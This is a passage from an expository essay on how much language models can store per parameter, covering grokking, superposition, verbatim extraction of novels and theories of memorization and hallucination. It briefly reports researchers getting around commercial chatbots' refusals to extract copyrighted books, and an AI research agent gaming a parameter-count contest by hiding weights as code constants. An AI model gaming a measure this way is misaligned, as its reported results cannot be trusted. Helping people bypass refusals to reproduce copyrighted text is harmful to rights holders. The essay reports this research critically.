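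*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this difference between facts and skills to explain why small models have caught up with much larger ones from a few years earlier on tests of reasoning, but have shown little improvement in recalling obscure facts. The Densing Law holds that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, accuracy on the paper's questions should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is what one would expect if facts resist compression, but it doesn't prove that they do, because developers may also have cared less about obscure facts than about reasoning.

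### Rules and tables

A skill can take far more bits to store as a list of answers than as a method. There are 10^20 ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits, and each sum takes about 34 bits, so a complete addition table would fill more than 400 billion gigabytes. The method children learn at school for adding any two of these numbers fits on a page.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add such numbers. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The contest began with two networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, built by AI coding agents. By April 2026 the smallest trained network had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10. Both scored 100%.

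In this case a parameter-count argument works. Even at 64 bits each, 62 parameters hold at most 3,968 bits, enough to store about 116 of the sums. The network got all 10,000 right, so it cannot be looking them up.

The contest also shows that a parameter count alone can be misleading. In October 2026 an AI research agent reduced the count to 5, according to its developer (Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*). Within minutes it then "reached one parameter" by rewriting the other four weights as constants in the program code. This only moved the information from the weights to the code, and a stricter count restored the figure of 5. Even the official rules do not count fixed encodings of each digit's position, although the ten-parameter network relies on one that repeats every 19 places.

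Researchers have looked inside networks that learned a similar skill, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 7 hours, 5 + 4 is 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the full addition table for a clock with p hours has p² entries, while the rule is a single operation. With 113 hours, the table has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits.

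Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that small transformers learn for this task. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add the two angles. The resulting angle gives the answer, even for pairs that were not in the training data. Networks typically use several such circles at once, and the numbers advance around each circle at a different speed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found three to eight speeds in transformers but about p/2 in another simple design. The same skill can therefore take up quite different amounts of space in different networks.

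Training does not necessarily find a very compact version of a rule, either. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of the table for modular division. With a modulus of 113, memorizing that half would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the capacity they measured. The smallest networks that learned the rule had only slightly fewer parameters.

A network may need more parameters to learn a rule than to store it. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated how much information the weights held at each stage of training. They removed detail from the weights for as long as the network's error stayed nearly the same, then compressed what was left. The compressed size rose while the network was memorizing its examples and fell sharply when it learned the general rule. Networks trained without any pressure towards simpler weights never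 learned the rule, and their compressed size stayed high. The number of parameters was constant throughout, so it could not reflect these changes.

### More features than neurons

Some people count neurons instead of parameters and make a different mistake by assuming that every feature needs its own neuron. A feature is a property of the input that a network recognizes, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Under that assumption, a layer of 10,000 neurons could represent at most 10,000 features.

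Networks can avoid this limit through superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, where each neuron counts as one dimension. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but three can be 120 degrees apart. Directions that aren't at right angles interfere, so activity along one also registers on the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, vast numbers of directions can be almost at right angles, so each interferes only slightly with the others, and the total interference stays manageable as long as only a few features are active at once.

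According to Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Elhage and colleagues popularized this idea in 2022. Researchers have since found about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and thought they had probably missed many times more.

The number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, but Adler and Shavit prove that it can compute far fewer. Suppose a network has to rearrange 1,000 yes-or-no features into an arbitrary order. Each of the 1,000! possible orders requires its own setting of the weights, so nearly all of them take at least log2(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. For m features, the requirement grows in proportion to m log m. They prove the same for networks that must detect m chosen pairs of features, and even for networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

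If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must also grow at least as fast as m log m. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. Superposition therefore allows a network to have many more features than neurons without increasing the number of bits its weights can hold.

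These bounds apply to arbitrary connections between features. A regular pattern, such as reversing the order, takes very few bits even for a million features. The proofs also cover only yes-or-no features, and they describe how the requirement grows without giving a number for any particular model, so they can't show that a model with 8 billion parameters lacks a certain skill.

### Strings with no shorter description

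Size on disk is a reliable guide to how many bits a target takes only for independent random strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. Since each description can specify only one string, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the method. When Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla to compress random data, the output was 0.8% larger than the input.

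The strings must be independent of each other and of everything else in the model, because a second copy of a random string takes almost no extra space. To be sure that a string needs as many bits as it seems to, one also has to know that it came from a random source, such as coin tosses. A pseudorandom generator can turn a 128-bit starting value into billions of digits that look random, but the program and the starting value are enough to reproduce them all.

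## How can a small model reproduce whole books?

Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, this is about 0.002 bits per token, so a novel of 100,000 tokens would get 192 bits, enough for 24 uncompressed letters. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of this size, has stored much of *Pride and Prejudice*. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested the model on passages from the novel. The stretches it could continue word for word cover 57% of the text.

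### An average share is not a limit

Storing an 80,000-word novel takes about 440,000 bits, about 2,300 times its share if the model's capacity were divided evenly among its training tokens. The model has room for about 65,000 such novels. Storing a hundred of them in full would use 0.15% of its capacity and still leave an average of about 0.0019 bits per token for everything else.

In total, the model could still store only about one token in 2,000 verbatim, at about 3.7 bits per token for unfamiliar English.

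The average also counts every copy of a text separately, although a model needs to store it only once. If the training data contained 2,300 copies of a novel, their combined share would be enough to store the whole book.

### What counts as extraction

Memorization means the text is stored in the model's weights, and extraction means getting the model to output it. The standard test, called discoverable extraction, takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The model here always picks the most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails.

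In ordinary use, however, most systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

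p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

We can compute p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a single pass over the true passage, without sampling thousands of outputs. For a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B has a p of 35%, so on average it produces the sentence about once in three attempts.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. This is a demanding threshold, because a 50-token passage reaches it only if the tokens average a probability of about 87% each. As a codelength, a p of 0.1% is 10 bits for the whole passage, compared with about 185 bits for an unfamiliar passage of the same length.

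### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that people can get language models to output parts of their training data word for word. Their later study *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) found that the share of training text they could extract grew with model size, the number of copies of the text in the training data, and prompt length.

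A failed extraction test may only show that the prompt was too short. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens at a time from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, they could extract about 12.5% of the book. With 800 tokens at a time, they could extract nearly 80%. But they could not extract some long sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prompt length they tried.

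Carlini and colleagues also looked for copies among generated images, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. An automatic comparison identified 94 training images that the model had reproduced almost exactly, or about one for every 3,700 captions. Because they tested only the most duplicated images, the rate for a typical image is presumably much lower.

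### Two hundred books

Rates like these describe a whole collection. To study individual books, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the 200 at random and the other half deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure academic works, and books by authors who were suing Meta. Ten of the models are known to have been trained on Books3.

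The test used overlapping windows of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the last, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each window served as the prompt, and the test measured the probability that the model would produce the other 50. A character in the book counts as covered if it falls within at least one continuation with a probability of 0.1% or more. The windows overlap so much because a model may continue a passage well from one starting point and badly from another a few words away.

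Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate of any model tested on random passages from thousands of other books in Books3, at only about 0.6%. But the same model covers 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage is 91% if a continuation must have a probability of at least 1%, and still 43% if the minimum is 50%. The model also covers nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Most of the 200 books have coverage below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B. The models can often reproduce only the copyright notice from such a book. The table shows how much the results vary for four models trained on Books3.

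| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9% | 56.9% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76.1% |
| *The Hobbit* | 0.1% | 2.0% | 19.8% | 68.7% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
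| *The Beautiful Struggle* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger models generally store more, but parameter count alone is a poor guide. Pythia 12B is larger than Llama 3.1 8B but reproduces almost none of *Pride and Prejudice*. Llama 3.1 70B covers 76% of *Ulysses*, while Llama 1 65B, which is nearly the same size, covers 1.6%.

In this last comparison, Llama 1 65B stored less of nearly every book than Llama 3.1 70B, even though it had roughly ten times as much capacity per training token. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion. Anyone judging by average capacity per token would have expected the older model to store more of each book.

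Results for one book do not carry over to another, even by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B covers 14% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* but none of his *The Beautiful Struggle*.

### A novel from six tokens

A model with high coverage may still be unable to write out a book. The window test supplies 50 tokens of the real text before every continuation, so anyone using this method to extract a book would already need half of it.

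Cooper and colleagues tried to get the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's opening. They gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens, and had it write 50 tokens at a time, adding each new piece to the end of the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the oldest ones dropped out, so from then on the model was continuing only its own output. Their program used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations open and settles on the most probable one, so the same opening always gives the same result.

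The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program replaced the stop signal with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

Nearly all of the novel must have been in the weights, because the other sources supplied too few bits. At one bit per character, the novel takes more than 400,000 bits. The six-token opening carries at most 120, even with a vocabulary of a million tokens. The chapter headings add almost no information, since they are numbers in order and the program inserted them where the model had stopped on its own. The researchers also tried a few openings and settings to find a combination that worked, but choosing among a few dozen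 options adds only five or six bits.

This is an extreme case, as Cooper and colleagues stress, and most of the other books they tested are nowhere near as extractable.

### Commercial models

Llama 3.1 70B is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Companies train commercial chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and many also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well. For each book, they gave the system a short passage from the beginning and after that only asked it to continue. With two of the systems, they first had to get around the safeguards.

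The measure counts only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and come in the right order. Even by this strict measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the *Harry Potter* novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, both without any attempt to get around safeguards. The longest unbroken match, from Gemini, was 9,070 words. The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini.

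Most runs recovered 10% of the book or less, but a low figure may reflect the model's safeguards more than what its weights store. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% of the *Harry Potter* novel because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers later restarted at each chapter, since a refusal at one point does not show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

The developers of these four systems have not published parameter counts, so the results cannot be converted into bits per parameter. They do show that the Meta model is not the only one that stores whole books.

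### What repetition does

Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on a realistic amount of data memorizes almost nothing of an average text. This is consistent with the extraction of whole novels, because an average can be low even when a model has memorized particular books. Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter* but fails to reproduce more than 99% of random passages from Books3. The findings also differ because Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their training data.

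Duplicates matter so much because training adjusts the weights to make the training data as a whole more predictable, and every copy of a text counts. A novel takes about 440,000 bits to store no matter how often it occurs. Storing it shortens the code for the training data by at most 440,000 bits if it occurs once, but by up to 440 million bits if it occurs 1,000 times. More copies also mean more exposures, which helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models store more facts.

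The books that models memorize best are mostly famous ones, which fits this explanation. Individual passages provide more direct evidence. In Cooper and colleagues' study, the seven largest models, which come from four companies, all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both regions contain well-known quotations that many websites repeat. Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes.

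The longest matches probably come from complete copies of the books rather than from quotations on websites. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted passages from three commercial models after some additional training and searched for them in two large collections of web text. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear there word for word, whereas 80 of the 81 books tested are in pirate libraries. The developers have not disclosed how many copies of each book were in the training data or how often training repeated them, so nobody outside the companies can plot the number of copies against the share of a book that a model stored.

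Models also memorize unevenly when developers fine-tune them on a small dataset. According to *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a small subset of the examples accounts for a disproportionate share of the memorization.

### Can a model be coaxed into printing anything?

A prompt can contain the text that a model outputs, as when someone tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence. Yet one definition counts a text as memorized if at least one prompt elicits it. AIhub's *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024) criticizes this definition, among others. Morris and colleagues treat extraction in general as unreliable evidence of memorization, and their models could also complete some texts that were not in their training data.

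Cooper and colleagues answered this objection by running the same test on four books published after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, which the model therefore cannot have seen. They tested about 62,000 windows from one of these books, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the continuation that the model was most likely to reproduce had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below their threshold. Longer prompts did not help. Ahmed and colleagues included a novel from July 2025 as a check, and all four commercial systems failed to continue even its opening.

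Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned such comparisons into a formal test:

1. Choose passages that were in the training data and comparable passages that were not, called controls.
2. Give the model the same kind of prompt for every passage and calculate the probability of each correct continuation.
3. Rank the controls and use one of the highest probabilities among them as the threshold.
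4. Count a training passage as memorized only if its probability is above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and the second-highest control probability as the threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging an unseen passage is at most 2 in 5,001, or 0.04%. This bound requires the controls to resemble the tested passages in everything except having been in the training data. Asking the model to repeat a given text raises the probability equally for both groups, so the threshold rises too and no passage exceeds it.

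A test on Wikipedia passages shows how much the length of the match matters. The model was OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and the controls came from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens exactly, it succeeded on 7.5% of training passages and 1.8% of controls, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions may have been good guesses. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only control the model reproduced turned out to have been in the training data.

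By this standard, part of Liu and colleagues' evidence is weak. They report that the commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of a book, but they count any match of five consecutive words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, from which a good model might reassemble short phrases, and Liu and colleagues did not test books that the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the long matches, which run to more than 460 words, are genuine. In the best case, GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of over 50 words cover 69% of the book. Across all the models and books in the main experiment, such matches make up less than 6% of the reported coverage.

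### Stored but out of reach

The controls also suggest that extraction studies miss much of what models store. One reason is that many of these studies require an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage that a model has no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

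A threshold such as 0.1% can also miss memorized text. For each of four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses a later book by the same author as a control. It removes quotations the model may have seen elsewhere, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. No remaining continuation in the control books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, so anything more probable than that is evidence of memorization.

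On this basis, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with the 10% in the table above. It has also memorized 53% of *The Hunger Games* and 31% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but practically none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The method can therefore give a negative result even for a book that was in the training data.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to 70 bits for 50 tokens. That is much less than the 185 bits of a typical unfamiliar passage, but still far too many for anyone to get the passage by repeated sampling. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, one could expect to recover only about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 19% with small errors.

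A parameter-count argument is about what the weights contain, so the relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* is 68.5%. That figure is a minimum, because passages below the threshold may still be in the weights in a form that this kind of prompt does not bring out.

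## Why do models store rare examples?

Language models best reproduce famous books, which the training data repeats many times. But even a model with limited space may have reason to store examples that appear only once, because Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that leaving them out can make a learning algorithm considerably less accurate. This may explain why image classifiers usually fit almost all of their training examples, even mislabeled ones.

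### What a single example is worth

Feldman treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of examples so alike that seeing one helps to classify the rest, such as pictures of owls at night within the class "bird". A subpopulation's frequency is its share of all data. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common, but many rare ones together make up a large share. Feldman models each frequency as a random draw from a list called the prior, and assumes that the learner does not know which subpopulation got which frequency and often cannot work out the label of one subpopulation from the others.

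Suppose a model trains on 1,000 pictures. Half of all data comes from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 very rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. (Feldman uses a prior of this shape.) On average, about 184 of the training pictures will be the only example of an uncommon subpopulation in the training set, and about 500 will be the only example of a very rare one.

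Storing the label of one of the 184 pictures helps with one in every 1,000 future pictures, while storing the label of one of the 500 is practically useless. But the learner has seen each of these subpopulations exactly once, so it can't distinguish the two groups and has to store all 684 labels to get the benefit of the 184.

The 684 subpopulations make up about 18.5% of future pictures. With two equally likely labels, a learner that guesses instead of storing gets half of these pictures wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of 34% here, because it must guess on pictures from subpopulations it has never seen.

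Feldman's theorem gives the cost for any prior:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among n training examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is a subpopulation's frequency and E is the average over the frequencies it could have. In the example, τ₁ is 0.00027. The guessing learner gets 342 single examples wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 is again 9.2%.

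Feldman also considers a more realistic case, the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal 15%.

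Guessing on single examples adds much error only when enough subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. With 10,000 training pictures instead of 1,000, each uncommon subpopulation in the first example would appear about ten times. Nearly all the single examples would then come from the very rare subpopulations, and guessing on them would add only about 0.3 points to the error. A Zipf distribution, however, has subpopulations of every frequency, so a larger training set would still include new ones worth storing.

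### Six thousand networks

Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it much more reliably when the example is in the training set than when it is not. For instance, if networks trained with a picture label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so only 10% of the time, the picture's memorization score is 0.85.

Removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained each network on a random 70% of the training pictures. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). For each training picture, they compared how often networks trained with it and networks trained without it classified it correctly. They measured its influence on a test picture by comparing how often the same two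 groups classified the test picture correctly.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them from training reduced test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of pictures at random reduced it by 2.6 points. The memorized pictures were more useful than average, although storing about a third of the labels added only a few points of accuracy. These labels take little space, since each is one of 1,000 classes and needs at most 10 bits. Roughly 400,000 labels therefore need at most 4 million bits, in a network with about 25 million parameters.

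The results on CIFAR-100 are closer to what the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of a memorized training picture and a test picture that it strongly influenced. When they removed these training pictures, at most 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these test pictures depended on a single training picture. Some pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, which exaggerates the benefit, but more than 80% of the influences were below the level at which such pairs were typical.

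Feldman also discusses an apparent counterexample. Arpit and colleagues found that some training techniques make networks worse at fitting random labels without making them less accurate on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. But with almost all of these techniques, the networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly, so they kept the kind of memorization that the theory is about.

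### Storing details that turn out not to matter

Feldman's theorem only requires a model to store an example's label, which takes a few bits. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the requirement to the examples themselves.

In one of their tasks, every example has d yes-or-no features. Each subpopulation fixes a few of these features and the rest are random, and the learner has to recognize which subpopulation a new example belongs to. After many examples from one subpopulation, the learner can identify the fixed features and discard the rest. After a single example, it cannot identify which features are fixed, so it has to store most of them, including random ones. A rare subpopulation can therefore take up more space in a model than a common one.

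The theorem states that, for certain tasks, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, M is the trained model, and P is the exact distribution that the examples came from. The left side is the number of bits the model reveals about the training set to someone who already knows P, so it counts only information specific to these examples, not general patterns. Ω(nd) means at least a fixed fraction of n × d bits. The model must take up at least that many bits, whatever its design or training method.

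For another task, the bound is more explicit. Each subpopulation has a random string of d bits. The learner sees the beginning of one such string, up to a random point, and must later predict the next bit after some other beginning of the same string. If its error is within ε of the best possible, the model must store at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits about the example, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is 430 bits out of an average of about 500. The learner has to keep nearly the whole string because any of its bits might come up, even though each test asks for only one.

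Brown and colleagues also showed that such details can be recovered in practice. They trained simple classifiers on artificial data of the first kind, then queried the classifiers to reconstruct the single examples, getting more than 97% of the bits right on average.

### From classifiers to language models

These theorems apply less directly to language models. Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent, and acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for natural language, where even a rare text has much in common with others. The theorems also apply only to learners with nearly the best possible accuracy. Morris and colleagues expect a model with a few billion parameters and trillions of training tokens to memorize little of an average text, so it may be far from that accuracy. The theory also doesn't explain why famous novels can be extracted, since they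 appear often in the training data.

Researchers still disagree about how much rare data a model should store. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that work based on Feldman's theory lumps together rare classes, unusual but valid examples, and errors. If a learner could separate valid examples from errors, it could store fewer examples without losing accuracy, but Feldman argues that a single example often doesn't give it enough information to do so. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues for storing more, on the grounds that rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

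Repeating Feldman and Zhang's experiment with a large language model would mean training it thousands of times. Most of the evidence about language models comes instead from comparing common and rare facts.

### Recall of rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question.

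People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents probably caused the correct answers.

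BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as BLOOM has.

The line that leads to that number shows how poorly ordinary training, which usually passes over the data about once, stores facts that it rarely encounters. It doesn't show how much space those facts need. At 2 bits per parameter, 10^18 parameters would hold about 150,000 times as many bits as BLOOM's entire 1.6-terabyte training dataset, so a far smaller model could store every document word for word. Kandpal and colleagues suggest training for more passes. They also found that giving a model the relevant paragraph greatly improved its answers, especially about rare facts.

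More recent results confirm that both size and frequency matter. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them automatically against databases. Their formula for the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The values of α, β and γ come from the data. The formula explains 60% of the variation among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within a single family of models. For the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22. Ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all 16 models.

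S is only a proxy for how often the training data mentions a particular paper, and each model could choose the references it knew best. Still, if recall of rare facts follows a sigmoid curve, extending a straight line from small models' low scores probably overestimates the model size needed for high scores.

The dependence on size remains, as the flat results for obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also suggest. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that models still fail on rare knowledge even though their average performance has improved.

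### What a small model gives up

When a model runs out of space, training drops rare things first. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks that learn several tasks at once, each consisting of features of decreasing importance. They proved that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task times the importance of the feature.

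Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each task's share of the data by the importance of its features gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task, and 0.05 for the most important feature of the rare task. A network with room for four features uses all of them for the common task. It starts to learn the rare task only when it has room for a fifth, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

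The same competition occurs over the course of training. In an experiment that withheld the rare task for long intervals, small networks learned a little of it each time it appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks so well that these updates were weak, so what they learned about the rare task accumulated. Huang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by mixing new tasks into ordinary training text, and found that only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

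This is compatible with Feldman's theory, which describes what a learner must store to be nearly as accurate as possible but doesn't imply that every model stores it. It also exposes a weakness in parameter-count arguments about skills. The small networks in the experiments with simple tasks were large enough to learn any one of the tasks on its own. They failed to learn the rare task because learning other tasks reduced the total error more. Training such a network specifically on the rare task could still succeed, so the earlier failure doesn't show that the network is too small for it.

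### Facts seen once and invented answers

Language models often answer questions about obscure facts with plausible inventions, called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination that applies to models of any size, so a lack of space cannot fully explain these errors.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the things seen only once to predict how often new ones will appear. If 20 of the last 100 birds someone saw were the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how often new text will state a fact missing from that data.

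A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. If 20% of the facts in new text are unfamiliar, a calibrated model must also produce unfamiliar statements about 20% of the time. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones.

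*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Roughly, the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and two small corrections. If the training data has 100 million birthday statements and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

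Facts seen once are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. A model could recall every birthday in that data and still invent the others, so an invented answer is not evidence that the model ran out of room. A model can avoid inventing answers by replying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but then it is no longer calibrated in this sense. Later stages of training have not achieved this, which Kalai and colleagues blame on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

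Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the predicted link. In very simple language models trained on facts about films, the rate of invention rose from almost zero to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. The rate rose only half as fast as the share because miscalibration also increased. Fine-tuned transformers also invented more when more of their facts appeared only once. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced inventions by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

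The bound does not apply to facts that the training data repeats. Most published papers appear in several places, such as other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because even a model with far more parameters than there are papers must use those parameters for many other things. Larger models scored higher in Smith and colleagues' tests, which fits this suggestion. But scores also rose with the amount of literature on a topic, so a model may give a wrong reference only because the right one appeared too rarely in its training data.

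## What have courts and regulators made of the argument?

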